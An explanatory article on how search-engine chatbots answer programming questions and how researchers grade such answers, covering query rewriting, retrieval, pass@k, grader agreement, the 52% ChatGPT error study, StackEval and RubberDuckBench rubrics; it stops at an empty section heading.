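# How well search-engine chatbots answer programming questions, and how to measure it when the wording changes

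## How a search-engine chatbot answers a programming question

A search-engine chatbot takes a question in ordinary language, can search the web, and writes one answer, usually with links to some of the pages it used. It writes the answer with a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to produce text, including computer code. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (Sielinski, 2026) calls systems of this kind "answer engines", and *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, 2025) calls them "generative engines". For programmers, they now do much of what search engines used to do together with Stack Overflow, a website where programmers post questions and vote on each other's answers.

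Google runs two such systems. AI Overviews are summaries on the ordinary results page, and they appear only when Google's systems determine that generated text would be especially helpful, according to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*. AI Mode is a conversational version of Search with more than one billion monthly users, according to Google's May 2026 announcement *A new era for AI Search*. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT offers web search even to people who have not signed in. Microsoft offers *Copilot Search in Bing*, which gives short answers with cited sources, and has also built search into its Copilot assistant. This kind of search is nearly all that Perplexity sells. The company, as quoted by Contrary Research, contrasts its "synthesized information" with the list of links that a traditional search engine returns.

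### From question to answer

Suppose a programmer asks, "In Go, how do I remove duplicate strings from a slice and keep the original order?" Go is a programming language, and a slice is its usual kind of list. A good solution is a short loop that records each string the first time it appears and skips any string it has already recorded. Go's standard library also has a function, slices.Compact, that removes duplicates, but only when they are adjacent. Sorting the slice first makes them adjacent but destroys the original order. The right answer therefore depends on the words "keep the original order", and the chatbot must not lose them at any step between the question and the answer. The chatbots' makers describe these steps, which shows where an answer can go wrong, but they don't give failure rates for programming questions.

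The system may not search at all. ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and the user can also start a search by hand. Otherwise, according to Popular Science's *How ChatGPT search works*, the model relies on its training data. Whether it searches also depends on how it is accessed. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a model with the web search tool can choose whether to search, while the search models in an older programming interface always search before they reply. The Go question isn't about current events, and a model could well answer it correctly from training alone. A wrong answer is more likely without a search when the software has changed. The slices package joined Go's standard library in August 2023, so a model whose training text ended before then would need a search to find it.

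If the system does search, it rarely sends the question as typed. ChatGPT typically rewrites it into one or more targeted queries, and may send more specific ones after the first results. In OpenAI's example, a researcher asks about the latest drugs that target CCR8 for cancer. The first query might be "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", and a later one might name a single drug and a conference. Google's method, which it calls "query fan-out", uses the model to generate several related queries and runs them at once. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, these might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals".

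That spread is useful for lawns, where the person asking may not know the options, but for code it can lose a condition. The Go question could become "golang remove duplicates from slice" and "slices.Compact example", neither of which mentions order. The model still has the original wording when it writes, so it may answer correctly, but the pages it retrieved will be about a slightly different problem. The rewritten query can also include things the user never typed. With memory switched on, ChatGPT may use saved facts about the user when it rewrites a query; OpenAI's example is a vegan in San Francisco who asks for nearby restaurants. A saved note that someone works in Python could presumably bias the search toward Python when the question names no language. This step is unusually easy to inspect in Copilot because, according to Microsoft, its Sources button shows the exact query sent to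 Bing.

In the next step, retrieval, the system finds web pages and passes their text to the language model. Google's generative features use its ordinary search index and ranking systems. To be eligible, a page must be indexed and able to appear in normal results with a snippet, and its site must be included in the generative features through Search Console, Google's tool for site owners. To appear in ChatGPT's results, a site must allow OpenAI's crawler. The best page for a question may therefore be missing for reasons unrelated to its quality.

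How much the model reads also varies. In OpenAI's simplest form of search, the model passes the question to the search tool and gets back a response based on the top results. A reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, can open a page, look for a passage within it, and search again if the results are poor. Developers can also set how much text from the results reaches the model. If they set a low limit, the model might see the code in a forum answer but not the comment below it that corrects the code.

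Who wrote the pages also matters. Mochizuki and colleagues put 280 political questions about Japan and the United States to GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini Flash 2.0, all with search switched on, and collected 4,200 answers. About 30% of the citations led to places where anyone can publish after registering, such as Reddit, X and personal blogs. That percentage may not hold for programming, where such sources are also less of a concern, since Stack Overflow lets anyone register and answer. For code, a page's age is at least as much of a worry as its author, because an answer from 2015 may still rank first even though it can't cover a function introduced in 2023.

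Mochizuki and colleagues, building on earlier work, describe the process formally. They treat the system as a function that takes the user's question and any personal information it holds, and returns a text. The system turns the question into a set of queries, uses them to find a set of sources, and summarizes each source. The model then writes the answer from the summaries. Real products may work differently, but in this scheme the summaries are another place where a detail can be lost. For example, a page that explains the limits of slices.Compact at length could be reduced to a line that recommends the function for removing duplicates.

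Google warns in its help pages that AI Mode may "misinterpret web content or miss context" and that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes". It advises users to ask several versions of a question. When confidence in a response is low, AI Mode may show a set of links instead, which is close to declining to answer.

The same question can get different answers because a language model typically picks each next piece of text partly at random, and the search behind it may return different pages. Sielinski measured one effect of this variation by repeatedly sending Perplexity, OpenAI's SearchGPT and Google Gemini 200 queries on each of three topics (bird feeders, running gear and multivitamins). One series ran daily for nine days, and another repeated the queries at ten-minute intervals. The mix of cited websites varied considerably between samples, although the pages mostly stayed the same.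 Sielinski tracked citations and did not grade the answers, so the experiment gives no error rate for code. But it suggests that submitting a programming question only once gives weak evidence of how well a chatbot answers it.

The links are the last part. In the formal account, each sentence of the answer has its own set of citations, which may be empty. According to OpenAI's guide, the links in the text show only the most relevant references, and the full list of pages the model consulted is often longer. Copilot Search lists the sources it used for an answer separately from related links it did not use. A link beside a block of code therefore does not prove that the code came from that page, since it may have come from another page or from training. OpenAI warns that results and citations "can be incomplete, outdated, or incorrect" and recommends opening the source. Checking whether the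 source supports the answer is separate from checking whether the code works.

### How other tools differ

Readers of a plain list of search results have to compare the sources themselves. Google still offers such a list through its Web filter, which shows text links without an AI Overview. Someone who follows a link to Stack Overflow sees votes, dates, rival solutions and objections in the comments. For the Go question, the reader might find a comment under the sorting method complaining that it changes the order. A chatbot merges all this into one text, which is quicker to read but gives the reader less information to judge it by.

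A chat model without search relies only on its training. It cannot pick up errors from a bad web page while answering, but it also cannot look up what has changed in a library since it was trained. Researchers have tested code from such models far more often than code from search chatbots. Their findings apply to the writing step but provide little evidence about retrieval.

A coding agent works inside a programmer's project, where it can read and change files, run the code, read the error message and try again. A search-engine chatbot normally suggests code and leaves the user to run it. Running code helps only if somebody checks the right thing. For example, if a programmer wants to remove the duplicate from the list "b, a, b" and get "b, a", code that sorts the list first will return "a, b" without any error message. The boundary between these tools is also shifting. In May 2026, Google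 announced agentic coding in Search, to build interactive visuals and small personal apps such as a fitness tracker. Using code to present an answer in this way is different from testing code that a programmer plans to use.

### What programmers report

Stack Overflow's annual survey is the largest recent survey of how programmers use these tools. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), published on October 6, reports that 83% of 16,664 respondents search online when they want an answer and 70% ask an AI. Respondents could evidently choose more than one method. Neither figure measures search-engine chatbot use, because a person who searches with Google may read only an AI Overview, and a person who asks an AI may be using a coding agent with no web search. Among AI users, 66% use coding agents and 63% use chatbots.

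Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) also asked how much people trust the output of AI tools or agents in their work. Of the 14,304 who answered, 48.0% chose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". Another 16.3% trust it for many tasks but not for important decisions, 16.3% for low-risk tasks only, and 6.6% for many tasks including important decisions. A further 12.3% do not trust it for most work tasks, and the few others were unsure or do not use AI.

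Stack Overflow adds up the four trusting answers to get 87%, compares this with 31% the year before, and calls it a huge increase. Trust may have risen, but the two figures are not comparable because the question changed. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) shows that the earlier surveys asked about trust in the accuracy of AI output on a scale that included "somewhat" and "high" trust, and that the 2025 version added a neutral option. The 2026 version has no neutral option, and most of its answers express trust under some condition. A programmer who doubts AI output and checks every line could have chosen a neutral or distrustful answer in 2025 and "when I can easily verify" in 2026 without changing their mind.

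Of the respondents, 52.1% called source attribution very important, 26.5% important and 14.0% somewhat important, about 93% in total. These ratings don't measure how many respondents open the links.

These percentages do not come from a random sample of programmers. The survey drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries, but respondents choose to take part, and Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and email list, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). Frequent users of the site are therefore more likely to see the survey. Programmers who have stopped visiting because a chatbot now answers their questions matter most here, but they are probably harder to reach. Stack Overflow's *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open (for human developers only)!* (2026) also lists Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Crimea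 as places where the survey software blocks access.

### Four outcomes and a mark for confidence

Trust is an opinion about answers in general, and to find out how good the answers are somebody has to grade them one at a time. Each answer falls under one of four outcomes. The exact tests take some care, but in outline:

- A correct answer does what the question asked under all the stated conditions and contains no false statement that matters to its use, like the Go code that keeps the first copy of each string in place.
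- A partially correct answer solves only part of what the question asked, or works for only some of the inputs or conditions, as the sorting method does when it removes the duplicates and loses the order.
- A wrong answer does not solve even part of the problem, for example because its code depends on a function that Go does not have.
- A declined answer is a reply in which the system says that it does not know or cannot answer.

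A separate mark for stated confidence records whether the chatbot gives a wrong answer, or the wrong part of a partially correct one, without indicating that it may be wrong.

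## What counts as a correct answer

When an answer contains code, "correct" can mean four different things:

- The code passes functional tests, in which somebody runs it on chosen inputs and compares the output with what it should be.
- Every statement in the answer is true.
- The answer addresses the question that the person asked.
- The answer agrees with an accepted human answer, usually the one that the asker on Stack Overflow marked as the solution.

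Researchers have used all four standards, and an answer that meets one can fail another.

### A short test in Python

Suppose someone who works in Python, a widely used programming language, asks, "How do I remove duplicates from a list and keep the order?" If the list is called xs, a chatbot might suggest either `list(set(xs))` or `list(dict.fromkeys(xs))`. The first turns the list into a set, which holds each item once but guarantees no order. The second makes the items the keys of a dictionary, which also holds each key once. Since version 3.7, Python has guaranteed that a dictionary keeps its keys in the order in which the program added them. A few lines are enough to separate the two:

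```python
def check(dedupe):
    assert dedupe([3, 1, 3, 2, 1]) == [3, 1, 2]
    assert dedupe(["b", "a", "b"]) == ["b", "a"]
    assert dedupe([]) == []

check(lambda xs: list(dict.fromkeys(xs)))   # passes
check(lambda xs: list(set(xs)))             # fails
```

Each `assert` line stops the program if the two sides differ. In the standard version of Python, the set method returns [1, 2, 3] for the first input, so it fails on that input.

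The choice of test inputs matters. If the only test were [1, 2, 2, 3], the set method would pass, because small whole numbers happen to come out of a small set in ascending order. With strings, the order can change each time the program starts, so the faulty code would sometimes pass if the second line were the only test. Passing a test therefore doesn't guarantee that the code is correct for untested inputs.

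The dictionary method is limited too, because it works only for hashable items, which are values Python can use as dictionary keys, such as numbers and strings. Given a list of lists, it stops with an error. A slower loop that compares each item with those already kept would handle that case. The question doesn't say what the list contains, so graders have to decide in advance whether an answer must cover lists of lists. An answer that gives the dictionary method and mentions the limit is safer than one that says it works for any list.

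### How the four standards come apart

Suppose the chatbot gives the dictionary method and explains that it works because dictionaries sort their keys. The code passes all three tests, but the explanation is false, and someone who believes it may later rely on a dictionary to sort something. A true answer can also be unhelpful. For example, "A set holds each item only once, and list(set(xs)) turns the set back into a list" doesn't help someone who needs to keep the order. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2024) describes a real case. Someone asked how public, private and protected access differ in Java, and ChatGPT replied at length with definitions of encapsulation and inheritance.

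Agreement with a human answer is the least direct of the four. The accepted answer to the Python question might be a loop that records the items it has seen. The dictionary method is just as good but looks nothing like that loop. An accepted answer can also stop working. One written for Python 2 might call `itertools.ifilterfalse`, which Python 3 renamed, so a copy of it would now fail.

Using accepted answers takes little work, though, because Stack Overflow has so many of them. For *Beyond Code Snippets*, Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,318 questions about 134 Java projects and used the accepted answers as a practical stand-in for correctness, without checking them independently. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a sample of 482 questions, and language models scored the replies from 1 to 10 against the accepted answers. Without any outside material, GPT-4o's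 average fell from 6.97 on questions posted before its training data ended to 5.97 on later ones, and Claude's fell from 6.59 to 5.44. Some replies also repeated the accepted answer almost word for word, so such scores partly measure what a model has memorized.

A search-engine chatbot has a further advantage on old questions because it can find the page with the accepted answer. This is not a problem for users, but a test built from such questions will overstate how well the chatbot handles questions that nobody has answered yet.

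Passing tests and matching an accepted answer are evidence, but not proof, that an answer is correct for the person who wants to use it.

### One run or several

The same wording can produce code that works in one run and fails in the next. Benchmarks, fixed sets of questions for comparing models, therefore often use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs produces code that passes the tests. With k = 1, this is the probability that a single run passes.

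To estimate it for one question, researchers submit the question n times and count the runs that pass, c. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no passing run. If 3 of 10 runs pass, pass@1 is 30%. For pass@5 the fraction is 21/252, so the result is about 92%. The score for a whole benchmark is the average over its questions.

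Pass@1 measures what a user gets by asking once. To benefit from the 92%, the user would have to collect five answers and pick out one that works, which requires a test or enough knowledge to solve the problem without the chatbot. An average pass@1 also doesn't show whether a chatbot fails the same questions every time. Suppose a chatbot always solves one of two questions and never solves the other. Its pass@1 and pass@5 are both 50%. If it instead solved each question half the time, its pass@1 would still be 50%, but its pass@5 would be about 97%.

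Another measure is how often every run succeeds. In *RubberDuckBench*, Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models 15 questions about code in particular software projects, three times each, and had people grade the answers. Grok 4 earned full marks on three questions in at least one run, but on only two questions in all three runs. The gap might well be wider for a search-engine chatbot. Mohammed and colleagues turned the models' randomness almost off, which ordinary chatbot users usually can't do, and their models did not depend on search results, which may change between runs.

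### Agreement between graders

Functional tests can't grade an explanation. Somebody has to read it, and two readers may disagree. The plain share of answers on which they agree is a poor guide, because two people who gave marks at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each grader uses each mark. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

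Suppose two graders mark 100 answers as correct or wrong and agree on 80. If each marks 50 answers correct, chance would produce 50% agreement, and kappa is 0.6. If each marks 90 correct, chance would produce 82% agreement, and kappa is slightly below zero, although they still agree on 80. Correcting for chance therefore matters most for a good chatbot, where nearly every mark is "correct". Fleiss's kappa is a related measure that also works for more than two graders. Weighted kappa is for ratings on a scale, and it treats 7 against 8 as a smaller disagreement than 2 against 8.

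For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the graders or chance. One version applies to a single grader and another to the average of several. Alebachew and colleagues had two engineers and a language model score the same 30 answers. The intraclass correlation was 0.82 for a single grader (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.90) and 0.93 for the average. If only one grader marks each answer in the main study, 0.82 is the relevant figure.

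Whether a language model can replace human graders seems to depend on the task. In that sample of 30, the model agreed with each engineer about as well as the two engineers agreed with each other (weighted kappa of 0.77 and 0.87, compared with 0.78). Mohammed and colleagues got worse results with a language model as judge. The intraclass correlation was 0.709, compared with 0.991 for their human graders, who took points off according to detailed rubrics, and the error exceeded 20% in some cases.

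Shah, Genc and Araci (2024) found in *StackEval* that showing the judging model a good human answer helps it assess other answers. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with human experts on whether an answer was acceptable 78.3% of the time without the human answer and 83.6% with it. Agreement rose to 84.4% when they also told the model to reason step by step. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement.

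The choice of judge can also change the scores substantially. On questions related to the Java projects, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave its own answers an average of 5.88, while GPT-4o gave Claude's answers 7.21. That difference is larger than Claude's drop on questions posted after its training. High agreement between graders also doesn't prove that their marks are right, because graders who share a mistaken belief will agree.

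### Where the 52% figure comes from

The often repeated figure that ChatGPT gets 52% of programming questions wrong comes from Kabir and colleagues, who manually analyzed its answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow's March 2023 archive. They pasted each question's title, text and tags into a new session of the free ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 and did not search the web. They kept the first answer, so the result describes a single run, as a user would experience it.

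The researchers labeled the answers sentence by sentence, checking them against the accepted answer as well as documentation, tutorials and blog posts. They built up the list of labels, or codebook, as they went. After two of them had independently labeled 20 answers, their agreement (Fleiss's kappa) was only 0.45. They merged redundant labels, sharpened vague definitions and relabeled 10 of the same answers, which raised it to 0.79. After another revision, it reached 0.83 on 20 new answers, the most informative figure because the labelers had not already discussed those answers. They then divided the remaining answers between them, so most of the 517 had only one labeler. The labeling took about 216 hours.

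Of the 517 answers, 52% contained incorrect information and 78% were inconsistent with the accepted human answer. An answer could be labeled inconsistent for offering four solutions where the human gave one, so the second figure is not an error rate. Almost half of the correct answers to debugging questions, which ask why code fails, used different logic or a different library from the human answer but produced the same output.

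The wrong answers contained four types of error, and one answer could have several:

| Type of error | Share of wrong answers | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 54% | ChatGPT misunderstood the question |
| Factual | 36% | It made a false claim, for example that a function solves a problem when it does not |
| Code | 28% | The code did not work or did not give the desired output |
| Terminology | 12% | It used a wrong term, or used a correct term wrongly |

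Of the code errors, 48% involved wrong logic and 39% involved wrong use of a function or library, including some that do not exist. Only 2% were syntax errors, which Python reports before it runs a program. Checking only that the code starts would therefore have missed most of the errors.

ChatGPT did better on popular questions. The share of its answers with an error was 45% for the most-viewed tenth of questions, 54% for those in the middle and 58% for the least-viewed tenth. The three groups were about equal in size. Questions in the first averaged more than 28,000 views, and those in the last about 42. People's everyday questions presumably resemble the popular group more, so even in 2023 the 52% probably overstated the error rate for a typical user. The type of question made no significant difference.

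Errors were also more common in answers to newer questions. The share with an error was 47% for questions posted before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, and 58% for later ones. Kabir and colleagues attribute both patterns to the amount of relevant material in the training data. That is plausible, but the newer questions may also have been harder. In a working paper described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*, Neha Sharma found that the share of previously unseen types of question on Stack Overflow rose by 8.6 percentage points within four months of the release. The newer questions came from almost exactly those months. If people had begun to take their routine questions to ChatGPT, the questions left on the site would have been harder for any model.

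### Does one false sentence make an answer wrong?

Kabir and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it had no errors of any type. Longer answers are more likely to fail this standard. If each sentence had a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, 46% of twelve-sentence answers would contain at least one error. A programmer who copies working code may never be affected by a wrong date in the last paragraph. Kabir and colleagues acknowledge that some answers were mostly wrong while others had only a few bad lines.

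It is hard to tell from their data alone how far this inflated the 52%, but StackEval, by Shah and colleagues, allows a rough comparison because it used a more forgiving standard. An acceptable answer may contain small inaccuracies that don't affect its use, but its code must work without editing, and the user must be able to proceed without further help. Even so, GPT-3.5 Turbo failed on 45.6% of the main set of questions, close to the 47% that Kabir and colleagues found for questions posted before ChatGPT. The questions and graders were different, so the similarity may be partly chance. Still, it suggests that trivial slips do not account for most of the 52%.

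The same model can look much better on functional tests. *Why you shouldn't fully trust ChatGPT* (Garousi, 2025), a review of published error rates, cites a success rate of about 82% for GPT-3.5 on Python test cases, alongside the 52% error rate on Stack Overflow questions. The tasks differ as well as the standards for a correct answer. A test case comes with a precise specification, whereas a Stack Overflow question may leave the model to work out what the person needs.

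### How later models score

In a first attempt to update their result, Kabir and colleagues gave GPT-4 a random 21 of the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, and it answered 6 correctly. This small check can't give an error rate for GPT-4 because it left out the questions that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly, some of which GPT-4 might have got wrong. Answers also vary between runs, so GPT-3.5 might have solved a few of the 21 on a second try.

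StackEval gives a better comparison because all its models answered the same questions, again without search. The main set has 925 questions from January 2018 to September 2023, in 25 programming languages. A second set, StackUnseen, covers September 2023 to May 2024. A language model graded the answers against accepted ones, and these are some of the shares it found acceptable:

| Model | Older questions | Newer questions |
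|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54.4% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 74.2% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o | 83.0% | 55.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.5% | 76.3% |
| o1-preview | 95.5% | 83.0% |

By late 2024, the failure rate on older questions had fallen from almost half to less than one in twenty. The last few percentage points of that drop are somewhat uncertain, because even the best version of the judge disagreed with human experts on about one verdict in six. Every model did worse on the newer questions, though the better models' scores dropped less. StackEval did not test whether search would narrow the remaining gap.

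Later researchers have treated such questions as too easy. *CodeAssistBench* (2025) cites success rates of 83.0% on StackEval and 70.64% on InfiBench, another benchmark that draws on Stack Overflow, as signs that neither benchmark is very hard for recent models. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve generated code, lists several generations of models released since o1-preview, up to GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon in September and October 2026.

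The 52% figure is therefore far out of date as an estimate of how often a current leading model fails on an ordinary Stack Overflow question. The true figure is probably at most a few percent for older questions, though it may be higher for new ones. But the StackEval scores do not show how many answers contain a false sentence, because StackEval's standard allows small inaccuracies.

Recent models look less impressive by that stricter standard, at least on harder questions. *CodeSimpleQA* (2025), which measures factual accuracy on programming questions without running code, gives GPT-4o an average of 46.7 out of 100 and GPT-5 62.9. In RubberDuckBench, the 20 models made false statements in 58.3% of their answers on average, and even Grok 4, the best overall, did so on 6 of the 15 questions. Those questions require close reading of a project's code, so comparing the 58.3% with the 52% would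 not show that models have failed to improve. RubberDuckBench does show that a model released in 2025 could earn most of the available points, as GPT-5 did with 67.8%, and still rarely give an error-free answer.

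## What counts as a partially correct answer

In RubberDuckBench, models earned many of their points from partially correct answers. Such answers are hard to grade because "partially correct" covers both an answer that needs one more line and one that misleads the user. Researchers have studied this problem in chat models that don't search and, more recently, in coding agents. Their studies did not include search-engine chatbots, but the same grading methods would work for them.

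### Can the user finish the job?

A partially correct answer may leave out part of what the question asked. For example, someone who asks how to remove duplicates from a Python list and count how many there were might get code only for the removal. A user who notices the gap can easily fill it with one line that subtracts the new list's length from the old list's length.

Partial correctness is harder to judge for larger questions. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents why SimpleLogin, an email-forwarding service, sometimes sent replies to the wrong user. For a full answer, an agent had to show that two contacts can share a reply address, trace several replies to see which contact the software picked, and observe what happens to a reply that matches no contact. GPT-5.4 did everything except the last. Its answer could be enough for a programmer who wants to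 know why replies go to the wrong user, but one who has to rewrite the routing code also needs to know what happens to unmatched replies.

When code works for only some inputs, its failures may or may not be obvious. The dictionary method for removing duplicates stops with an error on a list of lists, but the set method loses the order without warning. The user's inputs also matter. A leap-year check that only tests whether the year is divisible by 4 is wrong for 1900 and 2100 but right for every year from 1901 to 2099. A hotel could use that code for bookings for decades, but a genealogist could not rely on it.

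If an answer's code works but its explanation is false, the user can finish the current task but may make a mistake in the next one. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Are We Ready to Embrace Generative AI for Software Q&A?*, report a ChatGPT answer that wrongly described a Java library as no longer maintained. A reader who believed that might replace the library unnecessarily.

The code may also be right for a different version of a library or language. Version 2.0 of pandas, a Python library for tables of data, removed the `append` method that many older answers use to add rows. The error message includes the name of the missing method, so a user can look up the replacement. Other changes alter the result without producing an error. For example, `7 / 2` gives 3 in Python 2 and 3.5 in Python 3. If the question specifies a version, code for another one doesn't meet the question's requirements.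 If it doesn't, graders need a rule, such as running everything on the current version.

Finally, a chatbot may offer several solutions, one of which is wrong. If it lists the set method, the dictionary method and a loop for the Python question, only the last two keep the order. Running all three on a good test will reveal this, but a user who copies the set method because it comes first and tries it on [1, 2, 2, 3] will see the right output and look no further. Graders have to decide in advance whether to score the recommended solution, the first one or the worst one.

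How much of an answer is right therefore matters less than whether the user will notice the error and can fix it with less work than starting again. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 66% of 31,476 respondents chose "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite" as a frustration with AI tools, making it the most common one. Respondents could choose several frustrations, and 45.2% chose that debugging AI-generated code is more time-consuming. Stack Overflow's blog post about the survey, *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), swaps these two percentages and so wrongly gives 45% as the "almost right" figure.

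The 66% covers AI tools of every kind. It doesn't measure how often almost-right answers occur, since a respondent who had seen a few could tick the same box as one who saw them daily. The share may well be higher among regular users, because 23.5% of respondents said they don't use AI tools regularly.

### Counting the tests that pass

The simplest partial score for code is the share of functional tests it passes, but an early study shows that this can add little to a pass-or-fail grade. In *Kattis vs. ChatGPT*, Dunder, Lundborg and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT-3.5 on 127 programming tasks from Kattis, an automatic grader that runs each program on a series of inputs and approves it only if it handles all of them. Kattis approved 19 programs and rejected 108. Only 19 of the rejected programs had worked on any of the inputs.

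Most of these partially correct programs were far from working. Eight passed only one input, and only three passed half or more. The median program passed 15% of its inputs. If Dunder and colleagues had given each program credit for its share of passed inputs, ChatGPT's overall score would have risen only from 15% to 18%. The 18% may be slightly too low, because grading systems of this kind often stop at the first failure, and a program that fails the fourth input might have passed the fifth.

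Even code that passes 90% of its tests may be useless. A function that checks passwords might have nine tests that enter the right password and one that enters a wrong one. Code that accepts every password would pass nine of the ten but give no protection. With 90 more tests that enter the right password, the same code would pass 99%. Conversely, a program that prints "b,a" where the tests expect "b, a" could fail every test, though the user can correct it in seconds. The share of tests passed thus depends heavily on the choice of tests. Grouping them by requirement helps. If code had to pass every test in a group to get credit for it, the faulty password function would score one out of two.

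Tests also miss faults that don't affect the output. SWE Atlas includes refactoring tasks, in which an agent reorganizes code without changing what it does. On tests alone, every model would have passed 60% to 80% of these tasks. The pass rates on the expert-written rubrics were about 15 to 40 points lower, partly because the agents had left old code in place.

### A middle category

An explanation has no test results to count, so graders often sort answers into "yes", "partially" and "no". Xu and colleagues sampled 40 Stack Overflow questions about Python and Java and asked seven programmers to judge GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers alongside the accepted human ones, in random order. One item on the questionnaire was whether the answer fully addressed the question:

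| Answers | Yes | Partially | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 52% | 21% | 27% |
| Accepted human answers | 84% | 2% | 14% |

If only a grader's "yes" counts as a success, the human answers lead by 32 percentage points. If "partially" counts too, the lead shrinks to 13 points.

That value can even reverse a ranking. The following numbers are invented. Chatbots A and B each answer 100 questions, and a partially correct answer earns a weight w between 0 and 1:

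| | Correct | Partially correct | Wrong | Score at w = 0 | Score at w = 0.25 | Score at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 60 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 62.5 | 65 |
| Chatbot B | 50 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 60 | 70 |

A's score is 60 + 10w and B's is 50 + 40w. They are equal when

w = (60 − 50) / (40 − 10) = 1/3

A is better when w is below one third, and B is better when it is above. Someone who can test and repair code might reasonably set w at a half or higher. For someone who pastes code without reading it, a partially correct answer may deserve a weight of zero, or a negative weight if the code does damage. No single weight suits both people, so a study should publish its counts of correct, partially correct and incorrect answers and let readers choose their own weight.

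A single "partially correct" category is quick to use, but an answer missing one line gets the same label as an answer with only one useful sentence. A rubric avoids this by splitting the judgment into smaller ones.

### RubberDuckBench and its rubrics

Mohammad and colleagues took their 15 questions from programmers' comments on proposed changes to 13 open-source projects. Claude Opus 4.1 rephrased the comments and picked out those that someone might put to an AI assistant, and the researchers checked its choices. Five questions concern Java, five Python and five C++. For each one, the researchers wrote a small program that demonstrated the right answer. They then drafted a rubric and revised it after trying it on a sample of model answers, which took about 12 person-hours per question. Every answer starts with full marks, and graders deduct more points for invented content than for omissions.

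One question is about `std::map`, a C++ structure that stores values under keys. A program can look up a value with `at` or `[]`. If the key is missing, `at` reports an error, whereas `[]` adds the key with a default value. A method marked `const` must leave its object unchanged, so C++ does not allow it to use `[]` on a map that belongs to the object. When a reviewer asked about the choice of `at`, the programmer replied that the context was `const`.

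The rubric has seven points:

- Two points are for whether `at` and `[]` differ. Graders take off 1 if the answer doesn't state either way and 2 if it wrongly denies a difference.
- Three points are for missing keys. Graders take off 1 if the answer doesn't mention that the two handle missing keys differently, and 1 if it doesn't mention that this code never looks up a missing key. If it presents missing keys as a real concern in this code, they take off 2.
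- Two points are for `const`. Graders take off 1 if the answer doesn't mention that the method is `const` and 1 if it doesn't explain that `[]` is not allowed there.

The deductions for missing keys could add up to four, so the 2-point deduction presumably replaces the 1-point deduction for not mentioning that the code never looks up a missing key. On that reading, four invented answers would score as follows:

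| Answer | Difference (2) | Missing keys (3) | `const` (2) | Total (7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "They differ. This method is const, so [] is not allowed." | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| "They differ. For a missing key, at reports an error and [] adds the key." | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| The same, plus "so at protects this code against missing keys" | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| "There is no difference." | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The top answer earns only 71%, although it gives the same reason as the code's author and the reviewer would probably need no more. A partial score can therefore go to an answer that is good enough. The third answer makes only true statements about C++ in general, but it applies them to a situation that cannot arise in this code, and it scores one point less than the answer that leaves the matter out. The flat denial gets everything wrong but keeps one point, because an answer that doesn't mention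 missing keys loses only two of the three points. If the other rubrics work similarly, even a worthless answer may score above zero, and an average of 60% is less impressive than it sounds.

The 20 models averaged 60.17%, and the best, Grok 4, reached 69.29%, but full marks were rare. Only Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 earned them in all three runs on more than one of the 15 questions, and each did so on two. Some models also rank differently by average score than by number of perfect answers. On Mohammad and colleagues' online leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4 averages 61.66% with no perfect answers, while Llama 3.3 70B averages 56.36% with two.

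Because the rubrics separate invention from omission, they also show why models lost points. OpenAI's o3 invented something on 10 of the 15 questions (66.7%, compared with an average of 58.3%) but still came fifth overall. DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 70B each did so on only 7, fewer than most other models, but scored lower overall than o3 because they left out more. A programmer can often spot an omission by comparing the answer with the question, but an invented fact about a library is harder to spot because it looks like a real one.

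With only 15 questions, small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better. Grok 4 was significantly better than only the seven lowest-ranked models. Models averaged 66.86% on Java and 50.44% on Python, but each average comes from five questions, and the Python ones may have been harder. The models date from 2025 and answered without web search. A search-engine chatbot might look up how `at` works and make fewer mistakes about the library, but it is less likely to find an explanation online of whether a particular program ever looks up a missing key.

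### Essential requirements

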